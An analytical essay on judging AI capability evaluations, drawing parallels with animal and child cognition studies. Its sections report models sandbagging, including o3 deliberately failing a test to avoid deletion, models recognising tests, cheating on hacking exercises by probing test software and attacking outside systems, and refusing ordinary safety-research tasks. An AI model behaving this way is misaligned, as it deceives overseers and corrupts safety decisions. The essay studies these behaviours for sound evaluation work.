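An animal may see a mark on its face in a mirror, recognize itself, and leave the mark alone because it doesn't care. Millière and Rathkopf use this example to show that a subject can have an ability and still fail because the test leaves out something needed to show it, in this case a reason to remove the mark. Plotnik and colleagues suspected the same of the elephants that ignored their paint marks. De Waal's young chimpanzees broke off a touch test because they preferred to tickle him.

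An experimenter who suspects that an animal or child is unmotivated can offer a better reward or end the session sooner. It is less obvious what motivation would mean for a language model. But a model can refuse to answer a chemistry question, and a tester who marks the refusal as a wrong answer learns nothing about how much chemistry the model could have supplied.

### What counts as trying

Philosophers have long explained an ability, such as being able to swim, as meaning that a person would succeed if she tried. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this idea to AI. In their account, a model has an ability if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. A model tries to do a task, in their sense, if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. This doesn't require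 the model to have a will or a desire, or to succeed.

They suggest checking from a model's behavior whether it is trying to do the task. Suppose a model answers "57" when someone asks for 23 + 34. If it is trying to add, its answer should change when the tester replaces 23 with 24 and stay the same when the tester only rewords the question. If the prompt also told the model to say "57" whatever the question, the answer would not change with the numbers, and the original answer, though correct, would be no evidence that the model can add.

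This check has a gap that matters for safety testing. A model that adds correctly but always reports one more than the sum would answer 58, then 59 when 23 becomes 24, and 58 again when the tester rewords the original question. It would pass both parts of the check, so it would count as trying to add and failing. The full definition handles this case better, because "reporting one more than the sum" explains the answers better than "trying to add" does. But a tester would have to think of that explanation, which would be much harder if the errors looked like ordinary mistakes. Harding and Sharadin accept that behavior may not settle what a model is trying to do, and that researchers may have to examine its internal workings.

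On this account, testers should also leave out failures where the model made no attempt. If a model refuses 40 of 100 hacking tasks and solves 30 of the other 60, its raw score is 30%, but it solved 50% of the tasks it attempted. The 50% may still mislead if the model refused the most harmful tasks and those were also the hardest, because its results on the rest would then be weak evidence of how well it could do on the ones it refused. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions about an ability when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions.

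### A model that never tries

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly changes how often a model tries to do something harmful, not whether it would succeed if it tried. The training changes the model little compared with earlier training, and its effects are easy to reverse. On this view, a model that used to write hate speech and now refuses has kept the ability.

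Their account has a problem if training works so well that a model would never try to write hate speech, whatever anyone did. Most people would say the model had lost the ability, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Philosophers have raised the same problem about people. Someone with a paralyzing fear of spiders would pick one up if she tried, but she can't bring herself to try.

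Harding and Sharadin can repair the account by adding a condition that other philosophers proposed for people. The subject must have a practically available action that would typically lead to success if tried. For a model that produces text, they suggest measuring how available an action is by the probability that the model produces text that counts as doing it. The perfectly trained model has no such action available, so it lacks the ability.

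The repair gives the right answer for a safety test, because an ability that nobody could ever bring out would do no harm. But it makes availability a matter of degree, and Harding and Sharadin set no minimum. For a dangerous ability the minimum should be very low, since even rare behavior will sometimes occur when a model has millions of users. A tester also cannot confirm that a model would never try under any conditions, because even a long series of refusals shows only that it did not try under the conditions of the test.

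Harding and Sharadin say that when a filter blocks a model's harmful output, the model keeps its general ability, but the combination of model and filter lacks it. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and only approved organizations can use Mythos. If Fable fails to help with an attack, that may be good evidence about the safeguards, but it is poor evidence about what the underlying model can do.

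### Testing versions that do not refuse

Developers can keep refusals from lowering the scores by testing a version of the model that they have not trained to refuse. Anthropic calls its versions "helpful-only". For Claude Opus 4.6, it tested several helpful-only snapshots, several snapshots with ordinary safety training, and the final release candidate.

Developers describe such tests in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes a test of how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. A helpful-only version of Opus 5.5 did better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's earlier *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also reports using a helpful-only version for this test.

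Refusals can also distort comparisons between models. The Opus 5.5 card reports that, in separate tests of how models behave as agents, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. If Anthropic had run the influence test on models that still refused, Opus 5.5 could have scored higher than the others just because it refused less often.

Refusals can also interfere with tests that ask for nothing harmful. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), at AISI, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed cases of sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 often refused the research tasks, citing concerns about their direction or scope. Testers can at least see and count refusals like these.

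A helpful-only version of a model may still hold back. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, warn that training aimed only at open refusals could leave hidden underperformance in place, so the model would attempt the task but do it badly.

### Answering as an average person would

A model can also fail while appearing to cooperate. Language models first learn by predicting text that people wrote, and what people are most likely to write is not always correct. For example, many people would give the tempting wrong answer to Hu and Frank's trick question about the price of a coat. A model that predicts what a typical person would write may give the same answer, even if it could work out the right one.

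In Harding and Sharadin's terms, the output is then directed at continuing a text plausibly, not at solving the problem, so it doesn't count as a failed attempt. Their check suggests that a tester could detect this by presenting the same question as part of an expert's answer sheet. The price of the coat has not changed, so a model that was already trying to solve the problem should give the same answer. If the answer improves, the model was probably imitating an ordinary writer the first time.

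Putting a few correct answers in the prompt can also help. Harding and Sharadin suggest that these examples show a model which task to attempt, whereas asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed once it is attempting the right task.

The habit may have contributed to the original GPT-4's low score in METR's tests. OpenAI's further training raised the score, though it may also have taught the model new skills. Developers now train models heavily to give correct answers, so the habit probably matters less than it did. It is unclear how much it still lowers scores on dangerous-capability evaluations.

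### Deliberate underperformance

A conscript who wants to avoid the army can misread an eye chart on purpose. The equivalent in a model is sandbagging.

The early experiments gave models an instruction or a reason to do badly. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI "scheming" with older attempts to teach apes language, describes two of them. In one, researchers told a model to answer incorrectly if a correct answer might provide dangerous information. It did, though it readily answered correctly under other instructions. In the other, researchers told a model with the goal of advancing mathematics that they would not deploy it if it got more than half the questions right. It did worse than without the warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

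O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research gave the model o3 a chemistry test along with a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing set, although nobody had given it the goal of preserving itself.

These experiments show that models can underperform selectively, and that a stated consequence can be enough to make them do it. They do not show how often models sandbag when nobody has given them a reason to, and none found a model sandbagging in a real dangerous-capability evaluation. Sandbagging also can't explain a high score. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in the company's safety framework, so if the model held anything back, it was not enough to keep it below that threshold.

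### How often models recognize a test

A model that underperforms only in tests has to recognize them. According to O'Brien, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. But it mentioned the possibility of being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A tester who relied on such remarks would have missed most of the cases where the model recognized a test.

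More recent models have gone further. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

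Anthropic has also looked for signs of evaluation awareness in models' internal activity. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company counted how often these signs were connected to a concrete choice the model made. The share was 43% for Mythos 5.2 and between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic did not say how the awareness changed those choices, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can tell whether the model held back, behaved better or just worked more carefully.

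Knowing that it is being tested may affect a model's behavior less than what it believes the test measures. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, a result OpenAI had not expected. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correctly describing what the test measured raised its success rate substantially. An incorrect description lowered it.

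peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports a tentative result that fits this. On a task built to tempt models into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The line told the model what the test was about as well as that it was a test. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

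Both studies measured behavior, so they do not show that awareness lowers scores on tests of ability. But Hsu and Arnesen's result suggests that a model could score too low without hiding anything, by guessing wrong about the purpose of the test. Some of Piaget's children may have failed in much the same way, by misjudging what the adult was asking about.

### Can testers detect sandbagging?

Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI, used a game between two teams to test whether models that hold back can be detected. One team prepared five models, all based on Meta's Llama 3.3, and trained two of them to do worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, each of the two had to score at least ten percentage points higher on at least one test, to show that it had the ability. The other three did not hold back, though the team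 could give them odd habits to make them look suspicious.

The second team had 160 hours of work to find the sandbaggers. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes to look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers. The team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, which can restore hidden performance. It found the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly, the same score it would have got by calling every model a sandbagger.

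The game was harder than a typical evaluation in one respect, because the first team was deliberately trying to fool the second. If a model began sandbagging by itself, its written reasoning might show that it was doing so, though it might also resist attempts to draw out its ability. The main game had only two sandbaggers, too few to estimate a general rate of detection. The results show that false accusations are as much of a problem as missed cases. A developer who keeps getting false alarms may start to ignore them.

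Crude sandbagging can be easier to spot. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), a small Llama model told to underperform on multiple-choice questions chose one of the same two letters 58% of the time. A tester could notice that pattern without knowing how well the model could do. Stronger models would probably sandbag less crudely. MindStudio, a software company, says that when OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to underperform secretly, monitoring systems rarely caught it.

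Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". But in its limitations, it acknowledges that the models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may be aware of tests more often, than Anthropic believes.

### A difference from animals and children

The animals and children in the earlier studies could be bored, distracted or confused, but they are not known to have hidden an ability because of what the experimenters would do with the result. A chimpanzee that stops working to play has nothing to gain or lose from its average score. A child who says the longer row has more counters is probably giving the answer she believes, or the one she thinks the adult wants.

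Bitterman's method of varying the conditions relies on the subject having no interest in what the tester concludes. If a fish kept failing however hungry it was, he could treat that as some evidence that it lacked the ability. A model that underperformed to avoid restrictions could fail under every condition in which it recognized the test, so its repeated failures would be much weaker evidence. Making the purpose of the test clearer, which should help a confused child, could give such a model more reason to fail.

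## Does extra help reveal an ability or supply it?

Most remedies for under-attribution give the subject more help. Researchers took away a chimpanzee's stick, let a teddy bear rearrange the counters, or gave a model a debugger and 50 million tokens, and scores went up. A skeptic can object that any subject will succeed with enough help. A child will write a perfect sentence if an adult holds her hand and moves the pencil. A higher score therefore doesn't prove that the subject had an ability the first test missed, because the help itself may have produced the improvement.

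Researchers have made this mistake several times, usually in good faith.

### Helpers who knew the answer

Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums, answered questions by tapping a hoof until the questioner's expression changed. An official German study concluded in 1904 that his abilities were genuine, and he could perform even when his trainer was away. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had found the explanation by 1907. Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. Pfungst gave the answer away with his own face even when he tried not to.

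Facilitated communication did far more harm. A helper called a facilitator supports the hand or arm of a person who cannot speak, often because of autism, while that person types. The method spread through the United States in the early 1990s, and people whom doctors had considered severely intellectually disabled seemed to be writing fluent sentences. Supporters said that poor hand control had hidden these people's intelligence. This was a reasonable idea, similar to the one that proved right about chimpanzees and the stick.

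In 1993 Douglas Wheeler and colleagues tested 12 people with autism at a center in New York State who typed with help from a facilitator. They showed the typist and the facilitator a picture each, and neither could see the other's. When the pictures differed, no typist named their own picture, and some named the facilitator's. The facilitators had been writing the messages without realizing it. By then, some messages typed with facilitators had accused parents of sexual abuse.

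Pfungst and Wheeler both left the help in place but took away the helper's knowledge of the answer. If the typists in Wheeler's experiment had needed only someone to steady their arm, they would have named their own pictures. The experiment showed that the typed words were no evidence of what the typists understood, but it did not show how much they understood.

Ape-language research went wrong more gradually. *Lessons from a Chimp*, by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI, describes how Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to a young chimpanzee called Washoe in the 1960s. The Gardners removed two obstacles that might have hidden an ape's ability. Washoe did not have to speak, which apes can barely do, and she grew up with people who treated her as their child. Within a few years she had learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water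 bird". Many people thought she had invented a phrase, but the researchers mostly wrote down the signing that impressed them and did not work out how often such combinations would occur by chance.

Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, at first hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, might one day interpret for wild chimpanzees. He recorded Nim's sessions on video and counted the signs. The recordings showed trainers unconsciously prompting Nim to make the signs they expected. One 16-sign "sentence" began "give orange me give eat orange me". Nim had apparently learned that he would get food if he kept signing. Funding for ape-language research collapsed after Terrace published his analysis in 1979.

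Terrace's work is strong evidence against the claim that apes produced sentences, but much weaker evidence against the claim that they learned what single signs were for. The upbringing that gave the apes a fairer chance also surrounded them with people who prompted them and wanted them to succeed, which made it hard to tell how much of the language came from the apes themselves.

### A climber that bounced

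A test can also give a subject the answer when nobody is helping. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants of six and ten months a wooden shape with googly eyes that kept failing to climb a hill. A "helper" pushed it up in one scene, and a "hinderer" pushed it down in another. Given a choice between the two, nearly all the infants reached for the helper. The team concluded that babies judge others by how they behave. To check that the infants did not simply like upward movement, the researchers ran versions without the social story, and the preference disappeared.

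Damian Scarf and colleagues noticed that the climber in the videos bounced up and down when it reached the top with the helper, but never bounced in the hinderer's scene. In *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012), they varied which scenes included the bounce. Infants tended to choose whichever character appeared with the bouncing. When the climber bounced in both scenes, infants split evenly between the two characters.

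Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied that the climber's gaze mattered. Infants preferred the helper when the climber looked toward the top of the hill, which made its goal clear. Hamlin argued that Scarf's version may have obscured that goal and so underestimated the infants. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, then repeated the study with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of 32 infants chose the helper.

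The largest attempt so far, ManyBabies4, used video instead of live puppets, and Hamlin took part. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2024) reports that 37 laboratories tested 1,018 infants and included 567 in the analysis. Among infants who saw the social scenes, 49.34% chose the helper. In a version where the characters pushed an inanimate object, 55.85% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from chance. If about half of the 567 saw the social scenes, the first figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points, which is small enough to rule out anything like the near-unanimous preference of 2007 in this version of the test.

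The dispute continues. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports that older infants looked more at a helper in a different story, involving a ball, and suggests that looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching. It may be, but a glance is also easier to explain in other ways than a reach. When researchers ask less of a subject, they remove reasons for failing but learn less about why it succeeded.

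False-belief tests that track where children look have run into similar trouble. In 2007 Victoria Southgate and colleagues reported that two-year-olds looked ahead to where a person with a false belief would search, at least a year before most children pass the Sally and Anne test. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju, & Csibra (2007)*, Hernik, Kampis and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with 160 toddlers, the original materials and two of the original researchers. Only about half of the toddlers looked to the right place, which undermines the original evidence. But this was true even when they did not need to consider anyone's beliefs, so the result is poor evidence that toddlers cannot understand false beliefs.

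A larger study by Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, handled this problem better. Pilot studies first confirmed that toddlers would look ahead to where someone was going. The main study then tested whether 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, looked differently depending on whether that person knew where to go. Unlike the 703 adults tested, the toddlers did not show the predicted difference. The researchers included Renée Baillargeon, whose work had done much to convince psychologists that infants understand more than Piaget thought. The study did not test false belief directly, because it used the simpler contrast between knowing and not knowing. Still, the result makes the early looking results harder to trust and strengthens Wellman's view that children's understanding of minds changes substantially in the preschool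 years.

### Telling a model whether it is right

Clever Hans could answer with any number by tapping until someone let him know he had reached it. Some AI tests work in a similar way. In half of the attempts in their study, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was right and stopped at the first correct one.

This feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated answers added 25.2 percentage points to the success rate when the model knew whether it was right and 9.3 when it did not. The study's ratios imply that the models' first answers were right about 24% of the time in both conditions, so repeated answers raised success to about 50% with feedback and 33% without.

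All three percentages measure something real. A person who asks once and trusts the reply gets the right answer about 24% of the time. The 33% counts every question on which the model gave the right answer at some point, even if it later changed its answer, so a user would still have to pick out the right one. The 50% is what the model achieves together with someone who already has the answers and rejects the wrong ones.

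Being told that an answer is wrong can help a model a great deal. Suppose a question has 20 plausible answers and a model has no idea which is right. Its first guess will be right 5% of the time. If it is told after each wrong guess and never repeats one, it will find the answer within 13 guesses 65% of the time. On Humanity's Last Exam, models with feedback took 13 answers to achieve 90% of their gain. The team had removed the multiple-choice questions because a model could have guessed the answers. On the remaining questions, a model has to come up with the candidates itself, which takes knowledge, so the extra successes are more than luck. They show that a model can produce a list containing the right answer, but an expert can also tell which item on the list is right.

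The 9.3 points are therefore the better measure of what further attempts reveal about the model, though even they slightly overstate its ability. The 25.2 points measure what it could do with a reliable checker.

Feedback made much less difference on the other tests. On SWE-Bench Pro, where models fix software, repeated attempts added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Models can already partly check their fixes by running the program. On the mathematics, command-line and medical tests, feedback had no significant effect on eventual success. McFadyen and colleagues consider this kind of feedback most realistic where answers can also be checked outside the test, such as by running code or verifying a formal proof, and less realistic for open-ended expert questions. Real users would therefore seldom have such feedback on questions like those in the test where it helped most.

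### Training that restores a skill and training that teaches one

Further training is the hardest kind of help to judge, because training is how a model acquires abilities. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid abilities on purpose. They trained small models to solve problems well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model if it did not. (Taylor and colleagues later prepared their sandbagging models in much the same way.) Greenblatt's team then tried to recover the skill without the password. Because they knew how well each model did with the password, they could tell how much of the skill they had recovered.

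On tasks that required a long answer, such as writing a program, training on one good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. One solved problem can't teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the skill.

Training a model to show its ability on a multiple-choice exam took a few hundred examples, although the researchers knew it already had the ability. The number of examples alone is therefore a poor guide to whether training has taught something new. The amount of information in each example also matters. The answer to a question with four options carries at most two bits of information, so 300 answers carry at most 600 bits, about as much as 75 typed characters, which is too little to hold the contents of an exam on dozens of subjects.

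An improvement that spreads beyond the kind of problem used in training also suggests that the ability was already there. Training on one category of mathematics problems restored performance on the others. In a model with both programming and mathematics locked, training on examples from one helped restore the other. If the examples had been teaching new skills, there would be little reason to expect programming examples to improve mathematics.

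Greenblatt and colleagues also tried training the locked model without examples, using only a signal for whether each answer was right. This recovered most of the programming skill. It worked badly for mathematics when the locked model imitated a model so weak that it almost never gave a correct answer, because this kind of training can only strengthen answers the model already sometimes gives.

These experiments probably make recovery look easier than it usually is. The researchers had trained the models specifically in the skills they then hid, which may have made those skills easier to recover. In a simpler experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to recover as models locked afterward. Training on examples from a weaker model often left performance well below what the locked model could do, however many examples were used. Greenblatt and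 colleagues point out that this weakens a 2024 safety test in which Anthropic trained Claude 3 on examples from an earlier Claude.

At the other extreme, very large amounts of further training can teach a model things it could not do before. Greenblatt and colleagues draw a similar line for prompts. They say a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and that a prompt is not reasonable if it effectively provides the ability. It is reasonable to ask a model to translate French like a professional, but not to paste in a French–English dictionary. A wide range of hints and worked examples falls between these two cases, and the definition does not specify how much help is too much.

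### Tests that make models look better than they are

Summerfield and colleagues wrote about Washoe and Nim because they see the same habits in research on AI scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They criticize claims about what models tend to do rather than scores on ability tests, but one of their examples involves human help. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had posed as a blind person to get a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block software. According to Summerfield and colleagues, a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing because the model had no web access, though people often cite the episode as a sign of the model's cunning. The prompts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much else the researcher contributed.

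They make a related complaint about the first sandbagging experiments. A model told to answer badly may only be following instructions when it does so, and the control condition did not rule that out. They also object to a study of cheating at chess that counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, since bad moves are unexpected too.

Summerfield and colleagues disagree with people who would accept weaker evidence here because the danger is so great. They argue that the importance of a claim should not change how one judges the evidence for it. They are right, but developers can still be cautious when deciding what to do. A developer who thinks there is a 10% chance that a model can help make a weapon may have good reason to add safeguards, without persuading itself that the chance is 90%. The same person can also worry about both inflated claims and scores that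 are too low. For example, Cozmin Ududec, of AISI, co-wrote both this critique and the study by McFadyen and colleagues.

Mitchell argues that benchmarks often overestimate what models can do in the real world. A model may have seen the questions in training, or adapted the answers to similar ones. It may also use a shortcut that happens to work on that benchmark. Exams written for people are especially risky, because they are designed on the assumption that nobody can memorize as much as a language model does. She also complains that AI researchers seldom report whether a model gives the same answer twice, or whether a small change to the question makes it answer wrongly.

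These are good reasons to be wary of inferring a broad ability from a score, but they do not show that the ability is missing. Mitchell quotes researchers who warned against inferring expert-level mathematical reasoning from success on competition problems. A model that does well in competitions may also reason like an expert, but its scores alone cannot establish that.

A model can also raise its score by breaking the rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked tried to cheat in some attempts at its hacking exercises. Some searched the internet for the solution, attacked systems outside the exercise, or probed the test software to see whether it would leak the answer. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than weaker ones.

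AISI used another language model to read the records of each run and find the cheating attempts. Asking the models about their own conduct worked badly, because they said it was wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. AISI reads transcripts by hand before publishing ability scores, and to the best of its knowledge those scores include no successful cheating. METR had more trouble with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cheating significantly affected the evaluation. Larger budgets and internet access, which testers add to avoid under-elicitation, probably also give models more chances to cheat.

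Some ways of cheating on a test reveal more about a model's abilities than others. A model that looks up a published solution gives little evidence of whether it could break into a new system. A model that breaks into the scoring software has failed to do the exercise, but it has carried out a real attack. Similarly, the horse Hans could not do arithmetic but was very good at reading faces.

### If an attacker could give the same help

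Someone assessing risk may reply that it doesn't matter whether the help reveals an ability or supplies it. If an attacker could give the model the same help, the risk depends on what the two can do together.

For hacking, this reply mostly works. Attackers have debuggers, can run scripts, and find out whether an attack has succeeded, so a tester can fairly tell the model when it has captured the flag. The reply also covers further training, if the attacker can do it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can train it on new examples, and the danger is the same whether those examples restored an old skill or taught a new one. Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately exclude abilities that only further training would bring out, so a developer that plans to publish the weights should use a broader definition than theirs.

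But even in hacking, an attacker may not get as many tries as the test allows. A model that can open a four-digit lock by trying all 10,000 codes will almost always fail if the lock allows only five tries.

The reply fails when the help comes from an answer key. The testers could give feedback on Humanity's Last Exam only because they had the answers. Someone who needs an unknown step in making a pathogen has no such key, and would not need the model if they did. Experiments do show whether a step worked, but slowly. If each one took two weeks, 13 attempts would take six months. A dead culture also does not show which of several steps went wrong.

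In other cases the attacker can supply the help but gains nothing from the model. In facilitated communication, the facilitator and the typist together produced good English, but the facilitator could have written it alone. Similarly, if an experienced virologist corrects every step of a model's plan, the result may be excellent even if the model contributed nothing useful. Testers therefore have to compare the helper and model together with the same helper working alone, as uplift trials do when they include a group without AI.

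Hints written for a particular exercise also make a score harder to generalize. A debugger is useful against almost any program, so a score achieved with one should be some evidence of performance on other targets, but a hint that the flaw is in the login page is useful only for that exercise. An attacker might find a similar hint for a real target, but finding it is often most of the work.

Some evaluations involve no attacker. They ask whether a model could evade its developers' control by itself, so a researcher who suggests TaskRabbit has supplied part of the ability being tested. Help that the model obtains on its own does count. In one of AISI's hacking tests, a mistake in the set-up had made the exercise impossible. Without being prompted to cheat, the model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure, which set off a security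 alert.

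## What justifies the conclusion that a model lacks an ability?

A model may still fail after testers have given it suitable tools, a large token budget and no answer key. Whether they can conclude that it lacks the ability depends on how likely the ability was before the test, how often the test detects the ability when it is present, and how much harm a wrong conclusion would do. A developer that cannot tell whether a model has the ability can apply the safeguards it would use if the model had it, and at least two developers have done so.

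### The usual null hypothesis

An experimenter normally starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption she keeps unless the data give her good reason to reject it. In animal research, the null hypothesis is almost always that the animal lacks the trait being studied. Psychology students also learn that rejecting a true null hypothesis (a Type I error) is worse than failing to reject a false one (a Type II error). Together, these habits make researchers slower to credit an animal with a trait than to withhold it. Andrews and Huss report in *Assumptions in animal cognition research* that the philosopher Elliott Sober sees this as a preference for one bias over the other.

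Andrews and Huss agree that the usual practice is biased, but they do not think the statistics justify the bias. A researcher who makes a Type II error fails to reject the assumption that chimpanzees lack some trait. The error seems mild because she has not claimed that they lack it. Many researchers, however, do claim that an ability is absent. Daniel Povinelli, whose chimpanzees begged from people with buckets on their heads, co-wrote a 2008 paper about the human ability to reinterpret the world in symbols. It concluded that "nonhuman animals didn't (and still don't) get it". If they do have that ability, the paper made a false claim, just as it would have if it had credited them with an ability they lack. Andrews and Huss call wrongly denying an ability a Type IIA error, and they see nothing in the statistical method that makes it safer than wrongly attributing one.

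They also doubt that anyone can say which traits deserve a skeptical null hypothesis. A textbook they cite advises choosing a dull result as the null hypothesis, but people disagree about which result is dull. Some would be amazed if chimpanzees could read minds, while others would be just as amazed if such close relatives of ours had none of our psychological traits.

The skeptics Povinelli and Jesse Bering argued that if the human brain gained new cognitive systems over the past four million years, researchers who insist on similarities will be unable to study what is distinctive about people or chimpanzees. The skeptical hypothesis is also often the better one to test, because it predicts a definite result that data can refute. For example, an animal choosing at random between two options should be correct 50% of the time. The hypothesis that the animal has the ability predicts no particular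 score, which was the trouble with Macphail's assumption of equal intelligence. But being easier to test is not a reason to believe the skeptical hypothesis when the results are inconclusive, and a scientist can stay undecided until there is more evidence.

An AI developer has less room to stay undecided, because it has to release the model with some set of safeguards, and if it chooses weak ones, it is acting as if the model lacks the ability. Andrews and Huss call the choice between wrongly attributing an ability and wrongly denying it "a wash" as far as the evidence goes. When safety is at stake, the developer can choose by comparing the consequences of each error.

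### The cost of each mistake

Suppose a developer thinks there is a probability p that a model has a dangerous ability. Let M be the expected harm from releasing a model that has it with weak safeguards, and R the cost of putting strong safeguards on a model that did not need them. Strong safeguards are the better choice if p × M is larger than (1 − p) × R, which means

p > R / (R + M)

If M is 20 times R, strong safeguards are worth having whenever p is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. If M is only twice R, p has to be above a third. The formula assumes that strong safeguards prevent all the harm, and nobody can measure M precisely. But it shows that a developer can have good reason to put strong safeguards on a model that is probably harmless.

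It also shows that R matters. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the delays and extra computing that resulted from stronger precautions that summer, after the company's models broke into Hugging Face and a new model, Astra, showed signs of exceptional hacking ability. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run for longer. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the monitored work.

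Needless restriction also harms users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the extra checks can slow or stop legitimate work, and the company at first let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. A hospital's security team that has to wait for access cannot use the model to find holes in the hospital's own software. Restricting a model needlessly can therefore reduce safety, and a developer that counts only the harm from misuse will restrict too much.

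### What a failed test proves

Imagine 100 models, of which 30 have a dangerous ability, and a test that no model can pass without it. If the test detects the ability in 40% of the models that have it, 12 of the 30 pass and 18 fail. All 70 models without the ability also fail, so 18 of the 88 models that fail, or about 20%, have the ability. If the test detects it in 90%, only three of the 73 models that fail, or about 4%, have the ability.

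A developer that thought there was a 30% chance its model had the ability should therefore lower that to about 20% if the model fails the weaker test, or about 4% if it fails the better one. If M is 20 times R, the developer needs strong safeguards at 20% but narrowly avoids needing them at 4%.

The starting estimate matters too. If the previous model had almost passed, the developer might start with a 70% chance that the new model has the ability. A failure on the better test would lower that to 19%, still well above the cutoff of 4.8%. When a model does well on all related tasks but scores low on one test, testers should suspect the test.

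Several weak tests can together provide strong evidence that a model lacks an ability, but only if they miss different models. It would take five independent tests, each detecting 40% of capable models, to bring the 30% estimate down to 4% or less. If all five use the same faulty scaffold, a model that fails one because of the scaffold will probably fail the rest, so the extra tests add almost nothing. They also add almost nothing if the model is sandbagging.

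Developers rarely know whether their test detects the ability in 40% of capable models or 90%. To find out, they would need models that certainly have the ability but do not readily show it. The password-locked models that Greenblatt and colleagues built come close. METR suggests, but does not require, running the whole evaluation on one to check that locking it does not change the final score. Passing this check would not be conclusive, since deliberately hidden abilities may be unusually easy to recover.

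A model can also fail every attempt at a task through bad luck. If its true success rate is q, the chance of five failures in five attempts is (1 − q)⁵. That chance falls to 5% when q is about 45%, so five straight failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to about 45%. The table shows how slowly this maximum falls as the number of attempts grows, and what it could mean for someone who gets ten tries.

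| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate compatible with the result | Chance of at least one success in ten tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | over 99% |
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 20 | 14% | 78% |
| 59 | 5% | 40% |
| 299 | 1% | 10% |

Evaluators commonly allow five attempts per task, as McFadyen and colleagues did. This works well for comparing models across many tasks, since the errors partly cancel out, but five attempts are too few to show that a model cannot do one particular task. More attempts protect only against bad luck. If the token budget is too small to finish the task, 299 failures are no more informative than one.

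### Why a score is a lower bound

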